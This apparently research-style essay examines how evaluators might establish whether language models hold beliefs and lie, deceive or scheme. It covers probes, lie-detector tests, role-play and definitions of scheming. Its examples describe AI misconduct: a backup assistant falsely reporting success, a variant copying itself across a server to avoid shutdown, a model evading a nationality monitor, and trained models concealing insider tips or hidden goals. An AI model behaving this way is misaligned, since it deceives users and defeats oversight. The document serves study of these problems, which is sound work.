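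In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) later set out the conditions an internal signal must meet to count as a belief. They accept that many accounts of belief do not require an internal representation, and they look for one mainly for practical reasons. An economist can offer someone a choice between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if it snows, and infer which the person thinks is more likely. A model cannot receive the dollar and might not care about it. But researchers can see every number inside a model and change any of them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its text.

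Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating a signal inside a model as a belief, and a signal can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. The first is accuracy, which means the signal should be right about most questions whose answers the model can be expected to know. True beliefs should help explain why the model performs well, and a signal that was usually wrong without affecting performance would explain nothing. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the high-quality internet.

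Coherence requires the signal to be consistent with logic and meaning. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the result. The signal should also treat combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", consistently with their parts. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but researchers can check that the signal does not mark both claims as true.

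A signal is uniform if researchers can read it the same way across different subjects. Without uniformity, a probe trained on settled facts might not work on the disputed or unknown questions that evaluators care about. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because a model that tracked truth differently in each area would still have beliefs in some sense. They also report weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the activation pattern separating true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positively and negatively worded statements.

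The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the signal when generating text. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers could alter the model's activations so that the signal marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers change the model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should follow the word with "is" instead of "are". But the effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goals, because a model whose goal is to deceive needs true beliefs as much as one whose goal is to inform, but uses them differently.

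The table shows how two signals could each meet some of these criteria and fail others. The first marks a sentence as true if it is true and contains no negation, and the second marks it as true whenever it contains no negation.

| Sentence | Is it true? | Signal for "true and not negated" | Signal for "not negated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | True | True |
| Paris is not the capital of France | No | False | False |
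| Paris is the capital of Germany | No | False | True |
| Paris is not the capital of Germany | Yes | False | False |

The signal for "true and not negated" is perfectly accurate on sentences without a "not", and it could work equally well for cities, animals and chemistry. But it isn't coherent, because it marks both sentences about Germany as false. The signal for "not negated" is coherent by this test on any subject, because it always marks exactly one sentence in each pair as true, but it is right only half the time. Neither set of results shows whether the model uses the signal.

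### Why a readable truth signal may not be a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann found problems of both kinds in real probes. They first rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 method, which trains probes on statements labelled true or false. They applied it to Meta's LLaMA 30b model and tested the probes on subjects left out of the training data. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer they read. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

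Levinstein and Herrmann next trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

The other method they tested, from Burns and colleagues (2022), needs no labels. It gives the probe a statement and its negation, and the probe returns a score between 0 and 1 for each, p₊ for the statement and p₋ for the negation. Training tries to minimise this quantity:

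(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalises scores that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises the uninformative option of scoring everything 0.5. But a probe that gives every plain statement 1 and every negated statement 0 gets a perfect result of zero without learning anything about truth. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes came close to this at two of the three layers they tested, where plain statements received average scores of 0.97 and 0.99 and negated statements received 0.04 and 0.01. Accuracy across their training runs was between 50 and 57 per cent. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide the difference between plain and negated sentences, but the same adjustment did not work here.

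Researchers can add negated statements to their data, but they cannot remove every property that coincides with truth. They can label only settled claims, and the true ones are usually also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and widely believed. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would still score well, but it could miss lies. For example, if a model repeated a popular claim that it internally represents as false, a probe that detects popularity would classify the statement as honest.

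Even a signal that predicts truth perfectly might not be the model's belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and reversing the answer. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from the uncle, but the uncle believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly. Similarly, a probe could extract accurate answers from information that the model uses differently or ignores.

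Chalmers distinguishes between information and use. Probes show that activations carry information about a fact, and interventions can show that the model uses it. In one experiment he discusses, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that probes could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the activations to represent a white piece instead of a black one on one square, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is stronger evidence that the network uses the information than the probes' accuracy alone.

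Evidence that a model uses an internal state isn't always enough to show belief either. Another group edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edited state guided some of the model's answers but wasn't coherent enough to count as a straightforward belief.

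These tests used older models, but newer work has not solved the problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many of the eight probes they tested failed on models playing characters who reject established facts. *Did you lie?* concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### Generalised beliefs, from tables to language models

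Thormann defines his generalised versions of belief and desire by their role in guiding behaviour. A system has a generalised belief that p and a generalised desire for q if it has states that meet two conditions:

1. Together, the states function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true.
2. The system could have had a sufficiently different belief with the same desire, or a different desire with the same belief, and either change would have led to different behaviour.

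A state "functions" to do something in this sense if it exists because it does that. For example, a designer may have intended it to do that, or training may have preserved it because doing that was useful. A state that training preserved because it usually tracked the facts can therefore still be a belief when it is wrong.

Thormann first tests the definition on a table. Its designer gave it four legs so that it would be stable and people could sit at it. If any influence on the world counts as behaviour, the table might meet the first condition, as if it believed that four legs are stable and wanted people to sit there. It fails the second condition because it cannot respond differently, for example by removing a leg to keep people away.

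A thermostat meets both conditions. If its sensor reads 18 degrees and its setting is 21, it turns the heating on. It turns the heating off if the reading rises to 23, or if the reading stays at 18 and the setting drops to 16. The reading and the setting can vary separately, and the designer intended them to work together to bring the room to the chosen temperature. The thermostat therefore has generalised beliefs and desires, although only about temperature.

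The same test could apply to a language model such as the backup assistant. Suppose the assistant's goal is to protect the files. It starts another backup after reading that the last one failed, and does nothing after reading that it succeeded. If its goal were to save electricity, it would delay the new backup even after reading that the last one failed. This behaviour is evidence for the second condition. The first condition also requires that the states producing the behaviour exist because they helped the model act successfully, which is plausible if training rewarded successful actions. In case D, neither the log nor the goal affects the assistant's reply, so the reply is not evidence of a belief about the backup.

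Generalised beliefs have to satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, but not uniformity. They need accuracy and coherence only as far as their function requires. Thormann suggests that a false belief that all of its users' ideas are brilliant might be useful to a chatbot trained to please them. The chatbot's praise would mislead people, but it would not be a lie, because the chatbot would believe it. Training could therefore turn a lie into an honest mistake by changing the belief, without making the chatbot any more reliable.

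Chalmers also thinks that thermostats plausibly have representations and goals. He sees this as an advantage, because researchers can study what guides a system without first deciding whether it has a mind. Critics could object that a simple mechanical explanation of a thermostat is better than one that mentions beliefs. Thormann accepts that this objection may trouble people who attribute beliefs based purely on behaviour, but he argues that attributing beliefs to a thermostat could still help someone who did not know how it worked.

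A more serious problem is that the generalised notion of belief may be too weak for a definition of lying. A manufacturer could make a thermostat that shows the chosen temperature under the label "room temperature". Set to 21 in a cold room, it would display 21 while its sensor reads 18. If the display counts as a statement, it is a knowing falsehood under this notion. The thermostat is not dangerous, so generalised beliefs cannot identify dangerous systems by themselves. They work better in a definition that also specifies what the beliefs are about. Thormann's definition of strategic deception, for example, requires beliefs about what someone else believes, which a thermostat cannot have.

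### From computations to beliefs

Even if everyone agreed on one notion of belief, an evaluator would still have to connect it to the numbers inside a model. "The assistant knows that the backup failed" is an intentional description, which treats the system as an agent with beliefs and goals. An algorithmic description covers which activations rise after a failure message and what those activations affect. The two kinds of description could be related in several ways.

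Beliefs would be easiest to detect if each one corresponded to a single variable inside the model, because a probe would only have to find that variable. Researchers have found such a variable for refusal in some models. This "refusal direction" is a pattern of activations that reliably causes the model to decline a request, and an evaluator can read it to find out whether the model is going to refuse.

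A network could also store the same fact in several overlapping ways and use different ones depending on how someone words a question. A probe trained on one of these representations might miss the others. Researchers who deleted one and saw no change in the model's answer might wrongly conclude that the model had not been using that representation.

In the hardest case, the model's knowledge is tacit, meaning that it shows in the model's behaviour but no particular part of the model represents it. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program might find these moves by searching through possible sequences of play, without representing the tactic anywhere. An opponent could predict its play by assuming that it knows the tactic, but a probe would have no specific representation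 to detect. A behavioural interpretationist can say that the program has this knowledge, while a representationalist would need to find a state that plays the right role.

Smith and colleagues do not find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models. They use it to show that a system can behave in a regular, intelligent way without a shared internal cause for a probe to detect. They think models that reason in their activations instead of in text might be somewhat similar, but consider this hard to predict. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Smith also thinks there is considerable evidence that networks represent many features as directions in their activations. He considers the stronger claim, that they represent essentially everything this way, much more speculative, and thinks finding more examples does not necessarily do much to support it.

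Some interpretability researchers reply that partial correspondences are already useful. Researchers found the refusal direction without a general theory of intention, and they can study other states without one too. Even when a state has no simple description, it helps to narrow its source from the whole network to half of it.

This is a good reason to continue the research, but it doesn't show that the states evaluators most need to read will be easy to read. A model may have a stable representation of the fact that Paris is in France and still have to work out from scratch whether a particular safeguard is adequate. Probes trained on labelled examples avoid some of the difficulty, since they can be useful before anyone understands the mechanism. But to label examples as lies, researchers already need to know what the model believes.

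### Gemini and the Qwen prompt

An experiment by Smith and colleagues shows how hard this labelling can be. They gave Google's Gemini a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) saying that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some versions of the prompt named both the model and its developer, and others named only the developer. The setup seemed a convenient way to produce lies. Gemini normally identifies itself correctly, so a researcher could label any claim to be Qwen as a lie. The prompt also contained no clue to Gemini's real identity, so a monitor that read only the text would probably not detect anything wrong.

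The researchers then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the false identity. It called itself Gemini again only after extensive questioning and convincing evidence that it should ignore the prompt, or in response to contrived prompts like those people use to bypass a model's safeguards. The researchers concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make its claim to be Qwen an honest mistake.

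They compared this with prompts from MASK, a set of honesty tests that assigns models various roles, such as a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. When the researchers followed these conversations with "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?", Gemini almost always returned to its usual identity. The same request worked when they had told it to "pretend" or "act like" it was Qwen. Prompts that assigned it obviously fictional characters or political figures also produced no lasting change, although Smith and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal.

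The plausibility of the prompt may explain the difference. Smith and colleagues asked four models whether they were likely to encounter each prompt in real use, and all four rated the Qwen-style prompts as far more plausible than the MASK prompts. The researchers thought the models might have taken "you" to mean any AI assistant, so they asked again about "YOU specifically". All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash still rated the prompts as plausible in most cases.

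Another explanation is that Gemini was following its instructions. Developers train it to obey the system prompt throughout a conversation, which could include keeping up a false identity. Smith and colleagues reject this explanation because Gemini did not hold on to the identity when they told it to pretend. This comparison is not decisive, because a model told to pretend can stop when someone says the roleplay is over, whereas a model told "you are Qwen" has no acknowledged roleplay to stop. The MASK comparison avoids this problem because the secret service prompt does not mention pretending, but that prompt is much less believable for an AI system.

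Evidence beyond Gemini's statements about itself could help to show whether it believed that it was Qwen or was only following an instruction about what to say. If it held the belief, this should also affect tasks that do not ask about its identity, such as choosing which company's documentation to consult about its own features. If it was only following the instruction, an internal representation of its real identity might still guide those choices. A probe could help with this test, but researchers would first have to show that the probe detected a belief and not just the name in the prompt.

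If a model's beliefs depend on context, researchers cannot assume that it believes the same thing in one conversation as in another. They also cannot rely on asking it in the conversation where they suspect a lie, because it may lie again. They then have to infer its belief from how it behaves in other contexts, which works only if the belief is stable across those contexts.

Chalmers suggests treating such cases as what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which someone has no definite belief but may have beliefs relative to a context. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable over time, though they think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single conversation. An internal definition of lying can allow for changing beliefs by referring to what the model believed when it made the statement. This makes the definition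 harder to check, because an evaluator needs evidence about that moment. It also means that whoever writes the prompt can affect whether a false statement is a lie. If a system prompt led the backup assistant to believe that failure messages in the log were harmless test entries, the assistant could read the failure, report a completed backup and still be saying what it believed.

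## Which internal states make a lie, a deception or a scheme

Suppose an evaluator has established that the backup assistant believed the backup had failed when it reported success. She can call the report a knowing falsehood. To call it deception, she also has to find out what the assistant was trying to do. To call it scheming, she needs to know the assistant's long-term goals and what it understands about the people overseeing it.

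These definitions form a rough ladder, on which each step up requires more facts about the model's states.

| Definition | What the evaluator must establish about the model | Internal facts |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood | It believes that something it stated is false | 1 |
| Strategic deception | It takes some claim to be false, it is trying to make someone believe that claim, and it is doing so to bring about some outcome | 3 |
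| Scheming | The same three facts, and also that the outcome is a lasting goal its developers did not intend, and that it understands people oversee it and could stop it | 5 |

Each extra fact about a model's internal states makes a definition harder to check. If an evaluator got each fact right nine times in ten, and her errors were independent, she would get every fact right 90 per cent of the time for a knowing falsehood (one fact), 73 per cent for strategic deception (three) and 59 per cent for scheming (five). In practice her errors would tend to occur together, because she has to infer the model's beliefs and aims partly from each other.

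### Knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues apply their definition to the model's final reply and ask what the model believed given everything before that reply, including its own reasoning. They accept three kinds of evidence for the belief. The earlier text may contain clear evidence, such as the failure log in case B. The model may state the fact once researchers remove the pressure to say otherwise, while changing as little else as possible. Or the model may have done well in training where doing well required learning the fact.

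Of the four backup reports, only the one in case B qualifies. The definition misses both the misleading wording in case C and deception by action. For example, an assistant that edited the log and let the employee read it herself would have deceived her without stating anything.

The definition also covers some replies that few people would call deceptive. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. If the model knew the right answer, the letter was a knowing falsehood, but the model probably wasn't trying to fool anyone, since it immediately explained what it was doing. Smith and colleagues think it may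 have wanted both to refuse and to obey the format instruction. They also mention that it might have wanted to deceive the user but couldn't suppress its usual disclaimer.

Philosophers disagree about similar human cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who cheated but tells the dean he didn't. He knows the dean won't believe him but punishes only students who confess. Under the traditional definition, he has not lied, because he did not intend the dean to believe him. Other philosophers hold that asserting something one believes to be false is enough for a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition is close to this view.

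A model can produce a knowing falsehood by chance. It scores each possible next piece of text, and a program then picks one, usually with some randomness. Shkolnikov showed two models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. When the program's settings allowed it to pick the false answer, about one answer in five was false, and this happened even when the model had scored the true answer higher. The false answers count as knowing falsehoods because the log was in the text the models were given.

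### From falsehood to deception

In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the philosopher James Mahon gives the traditional definition of deception. To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Unlike "lie", "deceive" is a success verb, which applies only if the person comes to hold the false belief. If the employee had distrusted the assistant and checked the files, the assistant might have lied to her without deceiving her about the backup. Deception doesn't require a false statement, or any statement. A householder who wants to catch a thief can deceive him without speaking, by packing a bag as if for a holiday.

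Mahon discusses several objections to this definition. One is that a person can also deceive someone by keeping them in a false belief they already have. The employee may have already assumed that the backup had worked, in which case the report only stopped her from finding out otherwise. Another objection is that a man might have no idea whether a bridge is safe but convince someone that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he seems to have deceived that person, though he never believed his claim was false.

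Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, adapts the idea for AI in *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023). Its definition of strategic deception, which Smith and colleagues also use, includes failed attempts. This suits evaluators, since a model that tries and fails to fool its testers is still worrying. Apollo Research also replaces "intentionally" with a reference to the outcome the deceiver wants, because it considers this nearly the same in theory and much easier to determine in practice. Under this definition, deception is more strategic the more consistent and planned it is. A pathological liar who tells many people unrelated lies does not qualify.

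This definition excludes Gemma's self-explaining answer and the falsehoods that Shkolnikov's models produced by chance, both of which count as knowing falsehoods. It adds case C, which does not count as a knowing falsehood, if the hiding served a purpose. In case B, the report was strategic deception if the assistant wanted to stop the employee from ordering another backup, but not if the assistant was only copying the wording of the previous night's report.

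The definition also leaves out habitual flattery. Smith and colleagues accept this because developers can measure flattery in a model's behaviour and train it away, whereas a model that deceives strategically might try to defeat the same measurements.

A detector of knowing falsehoods could still help with case C. Smith and colleagues suggest questioning the model after each test and checking its answers for falsehoods. If the employee asked whether last night's files were usable, the assistant would have to admit the problem, avoid the question or say something it believed to be false.

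### Ward and colleagues' war game

Mahon's and Apollo Research's definitions both depend on what an agent is trying to do, which is hard to establish in a machine. Ward and colleagues instead define belief and intention through behaviour. They use structural causal games, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what and what each player can see. Researchers can change one part of a game and work out how the players would then act.

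Their main example has two players, a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. The target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. The signaller gets 2 points if the target does not attack. It also gets 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

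In one stable outcome, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. Neither player can do better by changing its own policy. A weak signaller that defends gets 2 points, while one that retreats draws an attack and gets 1. Because the signaller always defends, the target learns nothing from seeing a defence, so it does best to assume the signaller is strong.

Ward and colleagues say that an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. To apply this to the target, they imagine a version of the game in which the target can see the signaller's strength and so would attack only weak signallers. In the actual game the target never attacks, which is how it would act if it knew the signaller was strong. The target therefore believes the signaller is strong, which is false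 one time in ten.

An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason for its choice. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) tests for this by checking whether the agent would be willing to choose differently if the outcome were going to happen anyway. The table shows the signaller's average points under two policies.

| Signaller's policy | If the target attacks whenever it sees a retreat | If the target never attacks |
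|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 3.0 |

If the target were never going to attack, the honest policy would be better. The signaller gives up honesty only because a retreat would prompt an attack, so it intends to prevent the attack.

The signaller deceives the target if three conditions hold: the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target has a false belief, and the signaller does not share that belief. All three hold for a weak signaller that defends. It does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or not.

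The conditions exclude accidents and errors. If one submarine sends another the true location of a minefield and noise garbles the message, the sender misleads the receiver without intending to. A tennis umpire who sincerely calls a ball in when it was out causes others to believe something false, but he believes it too.

A weak signaller has seen that it is weak, but the test for belief can't show that it believes this, because the signaller defends whether it is weak or strong. The test can show only that the signaller doesn't believe it is strong. This is enough for deception as Ward and colleagues define it, and it would also cover the man at the bridge, but a knowing falsehood requires the signaller to believe that it is weak.

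This account lies between internal and output-based definitions. It uses the terms belief and intention, but an evaluator applies it by changing the conditions and observing how the system acts, without examining its activations. In case B, she could rerun the conversation after telling the assistant that the employee will order a second backup whatever the report says. If the assistant then reports the failure, this suggests that it originally misled the employee to prevent the second backup. Like other behavioural tests, this can fail if the assistant suspects it is being tested. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

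### Passive, conditioned and tactical deception

Smith and colleagues also use altered conditions to distinguish levels of deception. They adapt a framework that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986.

In passive deception, the deceiver sends a misleading signal all the time and cannot stop. A stick insect's body shape, for example, fools predators. Conditioned deception is an innate or learned response to a cue. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. The model probably had no view about what Alice should believe. In tactical deception, the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone's mind. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to believe she has a good hand and fold, and she would play differently if she expected him to see through the bluff.

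A single observation is often not enough to distinguish conditioned from tactical deception. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden when its owner lets it out. It may have worked out what its owner would think, which would be tactical, or it may have learned that whining opens the door, which would be conditioned. Smith and colleagues suggest watching whether the dog changes its behaviour when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably following a habit, because a dog that was tracking its owner's beliefs would have reason to try something else.

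A machine learning example is harder. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. They biased the data so that the model earned more reward for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor and still influenced the decision.

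Smith and colleagues are unsure whether a detector of strategic deception should respond to this. The model may have planned to hide the information from the monitor, or it may simply have a habit of writing harshly about certain nationalities, though the applicants are treated unfairly either way. Before investigating, they would guess that it is a habit, because the training task was so narrow. One test would be to tell the model that nobody is monitoring its summaries. If it was planning around the monitor, it might then mention nationality openly, whereas a habit would persist. A detector of knowing falsehoods might not respond in either case, because a harsh summary need not contain a false statement.

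Shkolnikov ran a test of this kind on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading system called Alpha that had bought shares after a secret tip about a merger, and had to tell a manager, Amy, whether it had received non-public information. In some versions, the prompt said that Amy already knew about the tip. When she did not know, Gemma's preference for the concealing answer was 33 percentage points higher than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher, even though neither answer affected the profits. The models' preferences therefore depended on what Amy knew, which would not be true of a fixed reflex. But the effect was much larger with positively framed questions (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than with negatively framed ones (8 points and 1 point).

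### Role-play

Alpha is a character in a story that Shkolnikov's prompt supplied, which complicates every definition on the ladder. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case from the MASK honesty tests. In the prompt, a secret service agent knows about a security incident at the facility he guards, and the president asks him whether there has been a breach and whether the documents are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a short story in which the agent snaps to attention, keeps a straight face and assures the president that everything is secure.

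MASK counts this reply as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. The agent in the story is certainly deceiving the president. It is less clear that Gemini is deceiving anyone, since the only real reader is the person who wrote the prompt, and Gemini probably did not want to mislead that person. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it very often named AI safety researchers or engineers.

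Whether the reply is a knowing falsehood depends on what counts as asserting something. Smith and colleagues consider two answers and see a problem with each. If a model that knows it is playing a role always says something false, it does so even when its character tells the truth. If fiction is never false, a detector should ignore the whole reply, but evaluators would then have to decide which replies are fiction. On Mahon's account, actors and novelists do make statements but are not lying, because they don't intend the audience to believe what they say. An actor can still lie from the stage, for example by delivering a line about his short life to make the audience think he is really dying.

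It can be hard to tell whether a model is lying even when we know what it believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin, and used probes to measure how it represented false claims the character would have accepted. On their scale, 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Training the model on a character's answers made it reliably speak as that character but raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. Prompting it to play the character also changed them little. But training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of false claims about historical evils by 0.28.

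Sturgeon and colleagues are cautious about whether these probes track belief, but if they do, a model playing Darwin often says things it represents as false. A detector that perfectly identified knowing falsehoods could then flag a lot of harmless acting. Strategic deception excludes this acting because nobody is being misled. To apply the exclusion, an evaluator has to know whether the model and the person reading the conversation each regard it as fiction. A model that believes it is acting could still give instructions to a real trading system.

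### When deception becomes scheming

Apollo Research calls a model deceptively aligned if it has misaligned goals and uses strategic deception to achieve them. This is nearly the same as scheming, but as Apollo Research's *We Need A Science of Scheming* (2026) points out, a model can scheme only if it also understands and reasons about how people oversee it. Otherwise it would have no reason to hide.

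Two versions of case C show the boundary between strategic deception and scheming. In one, the assistant hides the corrupt files because it wants to avoid running the backup again, which is strategic deception for a minor end. In the other, the assistant is scheming. It has damaged the files by filling the backup server with copies of itself so that nobody can shut it down, and it words its report to hide this because it knows its developers would cut off its access. The employee could read the same sentence in both versions.

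Scheming excludes deception that the developers asked for. If a company secretly instructs its model to lie to customers to make more money, Apollo Research does not consider the model deceptively aligned, because it is doing what its designers intended. A search limited to scheming would therefore miss some serious harm, including harm to these customers, and would also miss a model that pursues a harmful goal openly.

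On the other hand, the definition covers models that have not yet done anything wrong. Apollo Research describes a model that has hidden misaligned goals but always behaves perfectly, because its developers would certainly catch any misbehaviour. This model still counts as deceptively aligned. A definition based on effects or outputs would not pick it out on its record, and an evaluator would need evidence of its goals beyond its ordinary behaviour.

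That evidence has to show that the goal belongs to the model and does not just come from the prompt. Apollo Research looks for goals that are stable across contexts. A model whose deception disappears when the prompt tells it to be honest has shown instances of deceptively aligned behaviour without being deceptively aligned. Shkolnikov also asks where the strategy came from. When the prompt gave Alpha a motive for concealment, explicitly telling it how to conceal the tip raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Even when the prompt supplies no strategy, the model may have learned one from its training data. Shkolnikov knows of no experiment that has shown a deceptive goal to originate in the model itself. A goal's origin may matter less for safety than its stability, because a model that learned a lasting harmful goal from its data would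 be just as dangerous.

Researchers also disagree about which goals scheming requires. The guidelines for human labellers in *SchemeArena* (2026) require both deliberate hiding and a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power. *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines "training gamers" as models that understand their training and try to score well in it, and schemers as those that do this specifically to gain power later for themselves or other AI systems. It also distinguishes the schemers that are trying to stop training from changing their goals. A model that hid its mistakes only to earn a higher score would be a training gamer but not a schemer.

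Whether a model counts as a schemer also depends on when it schemes. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* distinguishes models that scheme in their reasoning during training from models that eventually take substantial action to gain long-term power over their developers. It argues that the first is neither necessary nor sufficient for the second. For example, a model might adopt a plan to gain power only after release, so finding no sign of scheming in its internal states during training would not rule out scheming later. The second category is only partly defined by internal states, because it also depends on what the model does.

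The remaining fact to establish is that the model is aware of oversight, and this is easy to overstate. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that studies of scheming often describe models as having beliefs and goals without findings that justify it. It cites a study that asked models whether a given transcript came from an evaluation and described their success as "evaluation awareness". A model that can answer this question may never consider it unprompted. The evidence has become stronger since then. Apollo Research reported in January 2026 that recent models routinely reason about the purpose of a task, whereas its earlier tests had to make the oversight extremely obvious.

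### The honesty standard in Claude's constitution

The standard in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) combines parts of the whole ladder but is closest to strategic deception. It defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. As in Apollo Research's definition, an attempt counts even if it fails, but this standard is broader because the false belief does not have to serve any further outcome. The constitution also rules out white lies, such as telling someone that you love a gift you dislike.

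The constitution prohibits more than knowing falsehoods. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, so it should not say a bridge is safe if it knows nothing about the bridge. The constitution also tells Claude not to pursue hidden agendas, which would cover scheming as well as hidden agendas that are harmless.

Anthropic applies these rules only to sincere assertions. They do not cover performative assertions, which both parties know are not direct expressions of the speaker's own views. If a user asks Claude to play a secret agent, the lies it tells in character do not break the rules. A company that builds a product on Claude can also give it a different name and personality, such as "Aria from TechCorp". As Aria, Claude may decline to say which model the product runs on, but it should never directly deny being Claude.

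The exemption works well when the person reading the reply also set up the fiction. It is harder to apply when a company writes the role and a member of the public asks the questions, because the two may have different ideas of what is pretence. Anthropic allows companies to assign roles but not to have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. An evaluator checking a false reply against this standard therefore needs to know what the model believed about the world and whether it believed the user knew about the fiction.

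## How inner states are checked against outside evidence

Researchers need labelled transcripts to train a probe that detects when a model says something it knows is false, and more to test it. Because they cannot look up what the model believed, they take most of the labels from its behaviour, such as what it said in another conversation or wrote in its reasoning. Evaluators most need a probe when behaviour reveals nothing about what the model believed, but they cannot label those cases.

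Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity in testing lie detectors. To build a test, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a kind of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect in at least one setting. Suppose the backup assistant tells 100 lies, and researchers can confirm 70 of them because the assistant gives the true answer when they ask in another way. A probe that catches 63 of those 70 seems to catch 90 per cent of lies, but nobody knows how it does on the other 30, which may be the best hidden.

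How accurate the labels must be depends on what the detector is for. If it is one of several tools in an audit, it can be useful even if it picks up general misbehaviour instead of lying, so rough labels may be enough. A developer needs much better labels to claim, for example, that there is less than a 5 per cent chance that a model believes it has a goal of escaping. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that about 25 researchers voted on principles for evaluating deception detectors and agreed almost unanimously that any serious paper must explain its method for telling whether the model is lying.

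### Three working tests for belief

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three kinds of evidence as enough to attribute a belief to a model. The first, clear evidence in the conversation, is the easiest to apply. In many of their training transcripts, the assistant answers a question either truthfully or deceptively, and the user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" A "Yes" after a deceptive answer is false, and so is a "No" after a truthful one. The data include all four combinations of first answer and reply, so a probe cannot succeed by associating one of the two words with lying.

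The second test compares a model's answer with the one it gives without pressure. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions and kept only those a model answered with the same letter ten times out of ten. They then added a hint, supposedly from an answer key, that pointed to a different letter. If the model switched, they labelled its answer deceptive.

A model that sees an answer key might change its mind about the answer. The researchers partly avoid this problem by asking a follow-up question and applying the probe to the model's reply. One version asks whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. Replying "yes" would be false even if the key had persuaded the model.

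Under the third test, a model believes whatever it had to learn to do well in training. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model organism to answer questions about graphics chips by steering users towards renting them from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny having this goal. It does this only when its system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. Under this test, when it denies the goal to such a customer, it is knowingly saying something false. This label is less certain than the others, because a model might also do well by learning a reflex that involves no belief about its goals.

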